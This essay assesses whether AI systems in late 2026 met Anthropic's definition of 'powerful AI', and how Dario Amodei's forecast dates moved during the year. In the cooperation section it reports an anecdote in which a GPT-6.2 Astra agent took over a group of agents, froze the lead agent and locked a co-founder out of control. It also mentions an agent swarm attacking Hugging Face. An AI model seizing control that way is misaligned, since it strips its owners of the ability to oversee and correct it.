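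Several bottlenecks could stop one. Even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish, and experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Some improvements also have a limit. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast. The result could be only a brief burst of progress. METR's two economists don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming.

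A feedback loop below the threshold is compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled, because the company was still adding staff and computing power. Such a loop could also be enough to produce powerful AI eventually, but the sudden acceleration that Greenblatt thought necessary for early 2027 would be less likely.

Even a loop above the threshold might not produce powerful AI quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow abilities that a computer can check, such as improving algorithms, programming and mathematics. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI research doesn't generate. AI could then improve very rapidly at the tasks involved in building AI without meeting a definition of powerful AI that covers most fields.

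## Comparing the systems of 2026 with the definition

By December 2026, AI systems had advanced furthest at work that a computer can check. In November, one of them helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. The same month, OpenAI reported that its agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person more than two hours. Amodei's definition of powerful AI covers both computer-checkable work and these longer research tasks.

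### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Amodei gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. These zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

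Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The next day, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two tools confirmed that his final theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly, and several independent programs confirmed that the proof was valid. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the code to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

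Anyone can repeat the Lean check, so it hardly matters to the result that Alpöge works for Anthropic, or that the proof appeared in the week the company listed its shares. How much of the work Claude did is less certain, because the check doesn't show who had which idea and the account comes from Alpöge himself. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

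IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields Medalist James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution.

Very few mathematicians could have done Claude's part, so Claude probably meets Amodei's standard for proving theorems. But Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and a system smarter than a Nobel laureate should be able to do that too. We can't tell from a single success how often Claude would pick a good approach by itself.

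Benchmarks give a success rate, but under easier conditions than real research. OpenAI's main model of September 2026 scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics test and consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. It had 43 problems after Epoch corrected the test in June, so the model solved all but one. A score that close to the maximum can't distinguish this model from a much better one. Epoch's mathematicians had also chosen the questions and made sure they had answers, which is a large part of real research.

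### Intellect outside mathematics and code

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests of AI models on 20 November. The new version includes tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

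The judges of the test designs were specialists in that work, so they may have been stricter than most employers. But the definition requires the model to surpass such specialists, and a model that produced no useful designs is far from doing so.

Researchers at OpenAI describe a similar weakness. In a company survey and interviews, summarised by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage had developed solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought they were still better than AI at choosing research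 directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. They may overrate their own judgement, but they had little reason to understate the abilities of their employer's product.

METR compared the cost of AI and human research using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast version, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each percent, so they would have gained about 4 percent with $10,000, though the estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. AI was cheaper on small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best model, and newer models may well do better. The contest's organiser thought that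 about 70 percent of the AI's ideas were usable but that many weren't very original.

The evidence on writing is mostly opinion. Amodei's definition includes writing extremely good novels, but Mowshowitz considers AI "remarkably bad" at writing. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gives models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asks them to continue it. She finds it very hard to get good prose from any of them, though she ranks Astra well ahead of the rest. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls Google's Gemini Neon "great at writing". If informed readers still disagree about whether a model writes well, it probably doesn't write better than the best novelists.

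None of these results concerns biology, the first field on Amodei's list. But the definition requires AI to be superior in most relevant fields, and the models' weak judgement would probably hold them back in any field where much of the work is choosing which question to study.

### Using a remote worker's tools

Powerful AI must also be better than the most capable people at everything a person can do with a screen, keyboard and internet connection. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use test that Amodei cited to Patel, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 percent for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*.

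Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so the 65 to 70 percent that Amodei mentioned in February doesn't mean progress has stalled. A score's meaning also depends on whether it includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. A model that did three quarters of every task but finished none would score 75 percent with partial credit and zero without it. Astra's 72.6 percent means it fails more than a quarter of the tasks if only finished tasks count, and it may fail many more if the score includes partial credit.

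Small errors add up over a long task. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right item on a screen, Astra is correct 92.7 percent of the time. If a task needed 20 such steps and Astra never corrected a mistake, it would finish the task only 22 percent of the time (0.927²⁰). Agents do notice some of their mistakes, so the true figure is higher, but a skilled office worker almost never clicks on the wrong thing without noticing.

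Tests that use paid work are closer to what the definition requires. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web design. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects when the test first appeared. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.

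That is fast growth, although part of it comes from better software around the models. But Fable 5 fell short of an ordinary professional on about five projects in six, and the definition compares powerful AI with the best people in the world. Many of the projects require visual or audio work, which language models have been trained on less than code. Those projects still count in the comparison, because Amodei's definition includes making videos.

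Most recently, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. One small research organisation isn't typical of all employers, but Epoch's work is mostly reading, data analysis and writing, which ought to suit a language model.

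### Working alone for days or weeks

Anthropic reported in late 2025 that Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours and had built a chat application like Slack in that time, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If Amodei's "days" refers to the model's own working time, AI had at least begun to show this property before 2026. It is harder to complete tasks that would take a person days, and to do so as reliably as a good employee.

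METR's time horizons measure this. To estimate one, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One can write the curve as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that its 80 percent horizon was only 4 hours. If h is exactly 16 hours, then b is 1, and the model would succeed on 29 percent of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. It would reach 95 percent, which is closer to what an employer expects, only on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes or less.

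Horizons on METR's original tasks doubled about every four months. If that continued and the curve kept its shape, models would complete 80 percent of week-long tasks around spring 2027 and 95 percent around the beginning of 2028. The first date is before July 2027, when Greenblatt would call Anthropic's forecast false, and the second is well after it. So even on METR's tasks, whether models have this property in time may depend on the success rate required of a "smart employee".

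These calculations start from a weak measurement. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR (2026) take a person eight hours or more, so if a model solves most of those, almost no tasks are left to set an upper limit. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's earlier estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The November update adds much longer tasks for this reason.

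The trend may also be less regular than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption holds fairly well outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, so the finding casts more doubt on the speed of earlier progress than on comparisons between recent models.

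A more basic objection is that METR's tasks aren't much like real jobs. A computer scores them, they involve no other agents, few require the model to conserve resources, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because success on real tasks at OpenAI has also risen, though from a much lower level.

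In March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13 percent of those that would take four to eight. By autumn, the figures were 46 and 35 percent. Success varied a lot with the type of work:

| Type of task at OpenAI | Share completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
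| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder tasks, the figures understate the progress.

Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, yet it is a fifteenth of the 4 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while someone who knows the field might finish it up to ten times faster. The rest probably reflects the messiness of real work, which matters more for the definition than any benchmark score because an employee's tasks are messy too.

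Amodei also specified that the model should ask for clarification when necessary, as an employee does. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what its user wanted, and that most of the feedback he has seen is negative. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the model, he conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with. These are impressions from the model's first weeks. But this weakness matters more as tasks get longer, because an agent that misunderstands its task can waste days of work.

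### Equipment, copies and cooperation

The requirement that powerful AI be able to control laboratory equipment through a computer is probably the easiest to meet. A coding agent can already write and run programs, so it can send commands to any instrument that accepts them from software. This is an inference from what agents do on ordinary computers, and it doesn't show that an agent would run an experiment well. Mistakes may be harder to notice in an experiment than in code, because an instrument that is out of alignment may still produce plausible numbers, while a program with a bug often crashes or fails a test.

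The definition's number of copies is based on how many the computers used for training could run, while company figures mostly show how many agents people choose to run. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Both counts are far below a million, but the hardware could presumably run many more agents.

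Running a million agents around the clock would cost roughly $460 billion a year, based on OpenAI's figures. In October the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. If both numbers describe a typical researcher, an agent costs about $53 an hour. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and prices tend to fall, but a "country of geniuses" made of today's agents would be extremely expensive. Those agents would also fail at more than half of their two-hour tasks.

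The copies must also work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. This shows that models are getting faster, but comparing them with people would require human times for the same tasks. Anthropic's agents ported Bun far faster than one programmer could have, but that was the combined speed of many agents, and the definition concerns the speed of each copy.

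The port is better evidence of cooperation, because the agents' pieces had to fit together into one working program. Cooperation can also go badly wrong. Mowshowitz quotes Sy Campos, who reported that a content filter stopped the lead agent in his company's group of agents after his co-founder asked about an old security flaw. Campos said a GPT-6.2 Astra agent then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the co-founder out of his main way of controlling the group. One anecdote is little evidence of how often this happens, but a human deputy would be very unlikely to lock out the owner because a manager was absent.

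### Greenblatt's milestones

In a sketch for Redwood Research, Greenblatt set dated milestones on a path to powerful AI in March 2027, and most of those dates have now passed. He measured engineers' speed by its value to the company, so "three times as fast" means that AI helps as much as if every research engineer did everything, including design work and meetings, three times as fast.

He expected progress to be three or four times slower than in the sketch, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the sketch's March 2026. The table compares both timelines with what happened.

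| Date | Path | What people should see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Sketch | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most day-long tasks | Amodei had put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20% in February; OpenAI's agents completed 13% of 4–8-hour tasks |
| June 2026 | Sketch | Almost 3 times; most two-week tasks | Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview; its 50% horizon on METR's tasks was at least 16 hours |
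| September 2026 | Sketch | About 5 times; most tasks that take many months | Anthropic's staff reported about 12 times with the best internal model by October; OpenAI's agents completed 35% of 4–8-hour tasks |
| October or November 2026 | Sketch | AI usually completes huge, easily checked programs from scratch | Anthropic's agents ported Bun in July, with one engineer supervising |
| December 2026 | Sketch | AI does virtually all research engineering | METR found in October that people were still in control |
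| End of 2026 | Greenblatt's own | About 1.75 times; nearly day-long tasks | Speed-up probably higher; task length a little behind at OpenAI |
| February 2027 | Sketch | AI does virtually all AI research and development | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Sketch | Powerful AI | Not yet due |
| Early 2027 | Greenblatt's own | About 2 times; AI completes full-day tasks more often than not | Not yet due |

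The sketch was far too optimistic about the length of tasks AI could complete. In it, by September AI was completing most tasks that take many months, but OpenAI's agents were then failing at most tasks longer than two hours. Greenblatt's own expectation looks much more accurate. If OpenAI's 35 percent describes October, a straight line from March would reach 50 percent around March 2027, and an S-shaped curve would reach it about a month earlier. He may still prove a little optimistic, because tasks of four to eight hours are slightly easier than tasks that take a full working day.

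He had also suggested checking progress by halving METR's 50 percent horizon to estimate the horizon on engineering tasks inside an AI company. That estimate now looks too high. Halving the figure for Claude Mythos Preview gives at least 8 hours, but OpenAI's agents reach 50 percent at about 3 hours or less. If those agents are as good as Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, the right factor is at most about a fifth rather than a half.

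The speed of engineers looks very different, at least by their own account. From June, Anthropic's staff reported larger speed-ups than those in the sketch. Such reports tend to be too high. But Greenblatt had also estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent, and METR's figures imply that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by around 80 percent. If his estimate is right, Anthropic's engineers were more than ten times as fast by October.

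He more likely underestimated how much a given speed-up in engineers' work adds to progress. Agents can save a lot of time without completing long tasks, because a researcher can run several at once, discard the failures and divide the work into pieces the agents can manage. Anthropic may also be ahead of OpenAI in ways outsiders can't see. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data on its agents as detailed as OpenAI's.

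The port of Bun came at least three months before the sketch's date for comparable work, although one success doesn't show that agents "usually" manage such projects. Greenblatt's example, rewriting the Rust compiler in C, is also a port of an existing program. As in mathematics, AI reached the milestone early on work where a computer could check the result.

Greenblatt had also set out in advance how progress in 2026 should change people's forecasts. If the year went as he expected, he thought it would "pretty dramatically" refute Anthropic's view. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the sketch, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and he thought Anthropic should probably expect it later. The second case is roughly what happened. Even if AI had met the June milestones in full, including the two-week tasks, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI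 by early 2027 only to about 15 percent. AI did not meet them in full, so by his reasoning the probability is now below 15 percent.

### The verdict on each property

The definition describes one system, or several models working together, with all of these properties, but the best results of 2026 come from different systems. An internal version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude Fable 5 did best on freelance projects, and GPT-6 Astra led on OSWorld 2.0. Someone could combine them, but all three are language models with similar weaknesses, so the combination would probably still lack judgement and reliability on long tasks.

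Unreleased models could be more advanced. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR knew about those models and still found that people controlled the research, so any of them is unlikely to be powerful AI. The shorter list that Anthropic gave the government leads to the same result, because it also requires Nobel-level intellect across most disciplines and the ability to work alone for days or even weeks.

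| Property | Closest evidence | Verdict on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Riemann hypothesis; no useful test designs in METR's update | Partly met: probably in mathematics, but not in most fields |
| Better than the best people with all of a remote worker's tools | 15.8% of freelance projects; no model met Epoch's employee standard | Not met |
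| Works alone for days or weeks as a smart employee does | Runs of more than 30 hours; 35% of 4–8-hour tasks at OpenAI | Partly met: long runs are possible, but not with an employee's reliability |
| Controls equipment through a computer | Agents that write and run their own programs | Probably met for equipment that takes commands from software, but this is an inference |
| Millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed | About 30,000 agents on one Anthropic platform | Unclear: agents in use don't show what the hardware could run, or how fast each copy is |
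| Copies cooperate as people do | The port of Bun; the takeover that Campos reported | Partly met |

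## Tracking how the dates were restated

No system met the definition of powerful AI on 4 December 2026. Anthropic said on a web page in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that ends between April and June 2027. The company appears never to have withdrawn or amended that statement, but Amodei gave several new dates during 2026, generally later ones.

### "One to two years" in January and in June

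In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", which would be January 2027 at the earliest, though it might also be "considerably further out". He then made a slightly stronger claim, that there was "a decent chance" of it arriving in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few. He also asked readers to imagine advising a national security official about a country of geniuses appearing in "~2027", but he gave this scenario no probability.

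Amodei introduced the first of these claims with the words "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*". In that essay, published in October 2024, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. That year was then 15 to 27 months away, so "1–2 years" fits the old interval quite well. Counted from January 2026, the same interval leads to 2027 or the start of 2028. By repeating the interval and leaving out the year, Amodei presented a later date as something he had already written. This was probably careless rather than deliberate, since anyone can look up the older essay, but a reader of the 2026 essay would not learn from it that the date had moved.

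In February he gave Patel two numerical forecasts. The first was "a strong view—99%, 95%" that powerful AI would arrive within ten years, though earlier in the same conversation he had said 90 percent. The chance of being wrong is one in ten at 90 percent and one in a hundred at 99, so his spoken numbers are only approximate. The second forecast was a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three, which means February 2027 to February 2028, or February 2029 at the latest.

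In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was "likely" if the scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer". That would put its arrival between June 2027 and June 2028. The same interval in January had implied January 2027 to January 2028, so the forecast window moved five months later in the five months between the two statements.

A single five-month shift proves little, because someone who speaks in whole years would probably also round 7 to 19 months to "a year or two". But if a speaker keeps repeating the same interval, the forecast date moves a month later every month without anyone announcing a delay.

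Repeating an interval can also be perfectly rational. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds of powerful AI within two years and thinks the chance is the same in every month. If five months pass without it, and nothing else has changed, the forecaster should still give even odds for the next two years. But the original deadline is now only 19 months away, and its probability has fallen from 50 percent to

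1 − 0.5^(19/24) ≈ 42%

A forecaster can honestly repeat the same interval, but should also lower the probability of the old calendar date. Anthropic left its calendar date on the web page while its chief executive repeated the interval.

### From dates to pace

From September, Amodei wrote mainly about how fast AI was advancing and how fast it should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He argued that developers should slow down, and that "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. "Critical levels" is not his term for powerful AI, and "an extra year or two" can't be converted to a calendar date without knowing when models would otherwise reach those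 levels.

Amodei did worry that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A similar swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. But a swarm could take over the internet without being better than a Nobel Prize winner at biology or writing, so this was not a date for powerful AI.

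Amodei may have already allowed for faster progress in his dates for powerful AI, since in January he had written that the feedback loop "will accelerate rapidly in the coming months and years". If so, his dates depended on AI speeding up, and a sudden, large acceleration would give him no reason to make them earlier.

Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the prospectus for the autumn share sale raises the possibility of curing major diseases and also warns that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus closely and listed ten main points in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. None of the ten points is a date for powerful AI, so the prospectus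 probably didn't give one prominently. Companies can be held legally liable for what they say in a prospectus, which is a good reason to leave such a date out.

On 10 November, in a video for investors, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as Financial Express reported. *Machines of Loving Grace* discussed what might happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI exists. For the cures to arrive by November 2036, powerful AI would have to exist by November 2031 if they take five years, or by November 2027 if they take nine. The remark is therefore compatible with every date he gave in 2026 and doesn't show which one he now believes.

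Two weeks later, Amodei conceded on X that recursive self-improvement might need limits and that it would not be safe to let Claude carry it out alone. Tahiti Infos notes that he didn't specify where the limit should be. This matters because the earliest dates depend on AI speeding up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he wrote that "now everything is happening faster" and that he was convinced of the need to slow down.

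| Date in 2026 | Where | Words | Kind of claim | Implied window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | *The Adolescence of Technology* | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | Earliest possible date | From January 2027, with no end |
| January | The same essay | "a decent chance" in 1–2 years | Chance without a number | By January 2027 to January 2028 |
| January | The same essay | "a very strong chance" in "the next few" years | High chance without a number | By about 2029 |
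| February | Interview with Patel | "99%, 95%"; elsewhere 90% | Near certainty | By February 2036 |
| February | The same interview | "more like a 50/50 thing" | Central estimate | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029 |
| June | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "likely" after "only a year or two longer" | Forecast that depends on scaling continuing | June 2027 to June 2028 |
| September | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | "an extra year or two" | Delay he would like | None |
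| November | Investor video | "less than a decade" | Forecast about diseases | By November 2036, for the cures |
| November | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | "slow down enough to navigate it safely" | Recommendation | None |

### Comparing like with like

Confusing the earliest possible date with a central estimate can make it look as if a forecaster broke a promise, or hide that they did. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argued that Amodei's patient approach to legislation looked naive because powerful AI was, "by his estimate, one or two years away". That overstates his forecast. He had said it would take at least that long, and had then said there was a decent chance it would arrive in that time. Transformer's criticism still mostly holds, because a decent chance of something so dangerous within two years is reason enough to hurry.

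In October 2024, Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI was the start of 2026. By January 2026, 15 months later, it had become a year later, January 2027.

How far his central estimate moved depends on which early statement it is compared with. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said two, three or maybe four years, which meant March 2027 to March 2029. The longest version of his February 2026 hunch covers almost the same dates, although his stated confidence had fallen from 70 or 80 percent to about 50. But in his January 2025 essay on export controls, he had called 2026 or 2027 the most likely time. The February 2026 window starts about a year later than that and ends up to 14 months later.

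The sentence on Anthropic's web page fits badly with all of this. Repeating the earlier calculation for Amodei's February hunch gives a chance of powerful AI by 1 July 2027 of about 23 percent if his 50 percent covers one to two years, or about 12 percent if it covers one to three. His CFR answer had implied 19 percent, and the web page implied more than 50. So if his numbers meant what they seem to, by February 2026 Amodei thought the forecast on his own company's website would probably be wrong.

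Taken literally, his later statements rule out that forecast entirely. An earliest date of January 2027 excludes late 2026, and a year from June 2026 is June 2027, which is past early 2027. His intervals were too loose to insist on this reading, but they all moved the date later.

### A test for an honest update

There is nothing wrong with moving a forecast to a later date, but the audience should be able to see the change. Readers can check whether the speaker states the old date, admits that the new one is different, and gives a reason.

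Anthropic could pass this test with two sentences such as "In March 2025 we expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. We now expect it in 2028, because AI has improved more slowly at long, messy tasks than we assumed." The reason is the most useful part because it lets readers judge whether the new date has the same weakness as the old one.

| Statement | Old date named? | Change admitted? | Reason given for the change? |
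|---|---|---|---|
| January essay | No; it cites the old essay but replaces the year with an interval | No; it presents the claim as unchanged | No |
| February interview | Yes, after Patel raised it | Partly; he might be "off by a year or two" | No, only reasons for being uncertain |
| June essay | Not alongside the new date | No | No |
| Statements from September on | Not applicable, since they discuss pace or effects | Not applicable | They give a reason for future delay, namely safety |

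The February interview comes closest to passing. Patel read out Anthropic's forecast of "late '26 or early '27" and asked how it fitted with the company's cautious spending. Amodei replied that he had written in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". The essay itself uses the weaker "could", so he was remembering a possibility as a forecast, and he didn't use the weaker wording to excuse himself.

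He called this date a hunch too, and allowed for an error of a year or two. He was candid about the uncertainty, but he didn't quite revise the date. Shortly before, he had described his hunch as one to two or maybe one to three years, a range that starts in February 2027. A hunch of "2026, maybe 2027" puts most of the probability before then. He can't have held both at once, and listeners could reasonably conclude that the old date still stood. Allowing an error of two years on a date of 2027 also extends the forecast to the end of 2029, so it would take a long time to prove wrong.

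A weakness of this test is that statements without a date can't fail it, so a speaker who stops giving dates no longer has to explain why the earlier ones changed.

### Greenblatt's worry about a late admission

In autumn 2025, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he worried that if powerful AI did not arrive by early 2027, Anthropic and Amodei would not admit they had been wrong, or would admit it late "rather than revising predictions sometime in 2026".

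It is too early to judge whether Anthropic will admit a miss, because the period given on the web page runs until the spring of 2027. But 2026 is nearly over, and Greenblatt argued that a forecaster can see a miss coming and should report it before the deadline. By his milestones, signs of a miss were visible by the autumn.

Amodei's dates became later, but he didn't call this a revision. Anthropic left its original sentence in place, and neither he nor the company publicly connected it to the later dates. So Greenblatt's worry has mostly come true so far. In Amodei's defence, companies seldom annotate old web pages, and he answered openly about the forecast, though only when Patel asked. The June essay was about American policy, as was the submission for which Anthropic wrote the original sentence, so it would have been the natural place to tell policymakers that the expected date had changed.

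### The delay announced on 30 November

In the second pacing essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay was meant to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", as quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and alignment means getting it to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

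Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will postpone pretraining further if it considers the improvements insufficient in January, though small-scale internal research continues in the meantime. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait after finishing training on a model that advances the frontier. During that time, researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make the next generation more capable.

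The headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) is wrong about what was delayed. Anthropic postponed the start of training, and customers can still use all its current models. Amodei also rejected the word "pause" in the essay, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei describing the six-week delay as "very substantial". It is substantial by the standards of competition between AI companies. Mathur reports Amodei's explanation that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. But the delay is small relative to his forecasts, at about an eighth of the one-year window implied by his June essay.

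The announcement also went slightly beyond what Anthropic had told investors. Five weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did.

### Judging a forecast when developers hold back

Anthropic forecast on its web page that powerful AI systems "will emerge". If they don't emerge by the forecast date, the forecast is wrong, even if that's because developers decided to wait. A forecaster has to estimate how willing developers are to wait, and few people are better placed to do that than Amodei.

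The reason for a miss still affects what one should learn from it. Suppose AI could have met the definition in May 2027 but did so in August because developers slowed down. The web page's date would be wrong, but the reasoning about scaling and feedback behind it would be right. If nobody knew how to build such a system in August, the reasoning would be wrong too.

A six-week delay can excuse a miss of only about six weeks. If powerful AI arrives in October 2027 after such a delay, it would otherwise have come around the end of August, and the web page would still have been wrong. Waiting periods could lengthen the delay. If reaching powerful AI took three more generations of models, three 14-day waits would add another six weeks, or somewhat less because researchers can keep using older models in the meantime. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants the law to require waits of about 60 to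 90 days. Three of those would take six to nine months, which could explain a much larger miss.

A delay at one company explains even less, because the forecast wasn't limited to Anthropic. If several developers are only a few months apart, one that continues at full speed should reach powerful AI soon after Anthropic would have. Only an industry-wide slowdown could account for a miss of a year or more. Amodei has asked for such a slowdown, and adding his extra year or two to the window in his June essay gives June 2028 to June 2030. He was therefore recommending a delay about as long as the wait he had forecast.

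Such a slowdown would make the old forecast very hard to judge. If powerful AI did not arrive on time, Anthropic could say that it would have done so if developers had not held back, and a sceptic could say that it was never close. Outsiders would need to know how long each developer had waited and what its best internal models could do by the end of the wait. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could find this out, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic could help by publishing two dates now, one for development at its present pace and one for the slowdown Amodei recommends.

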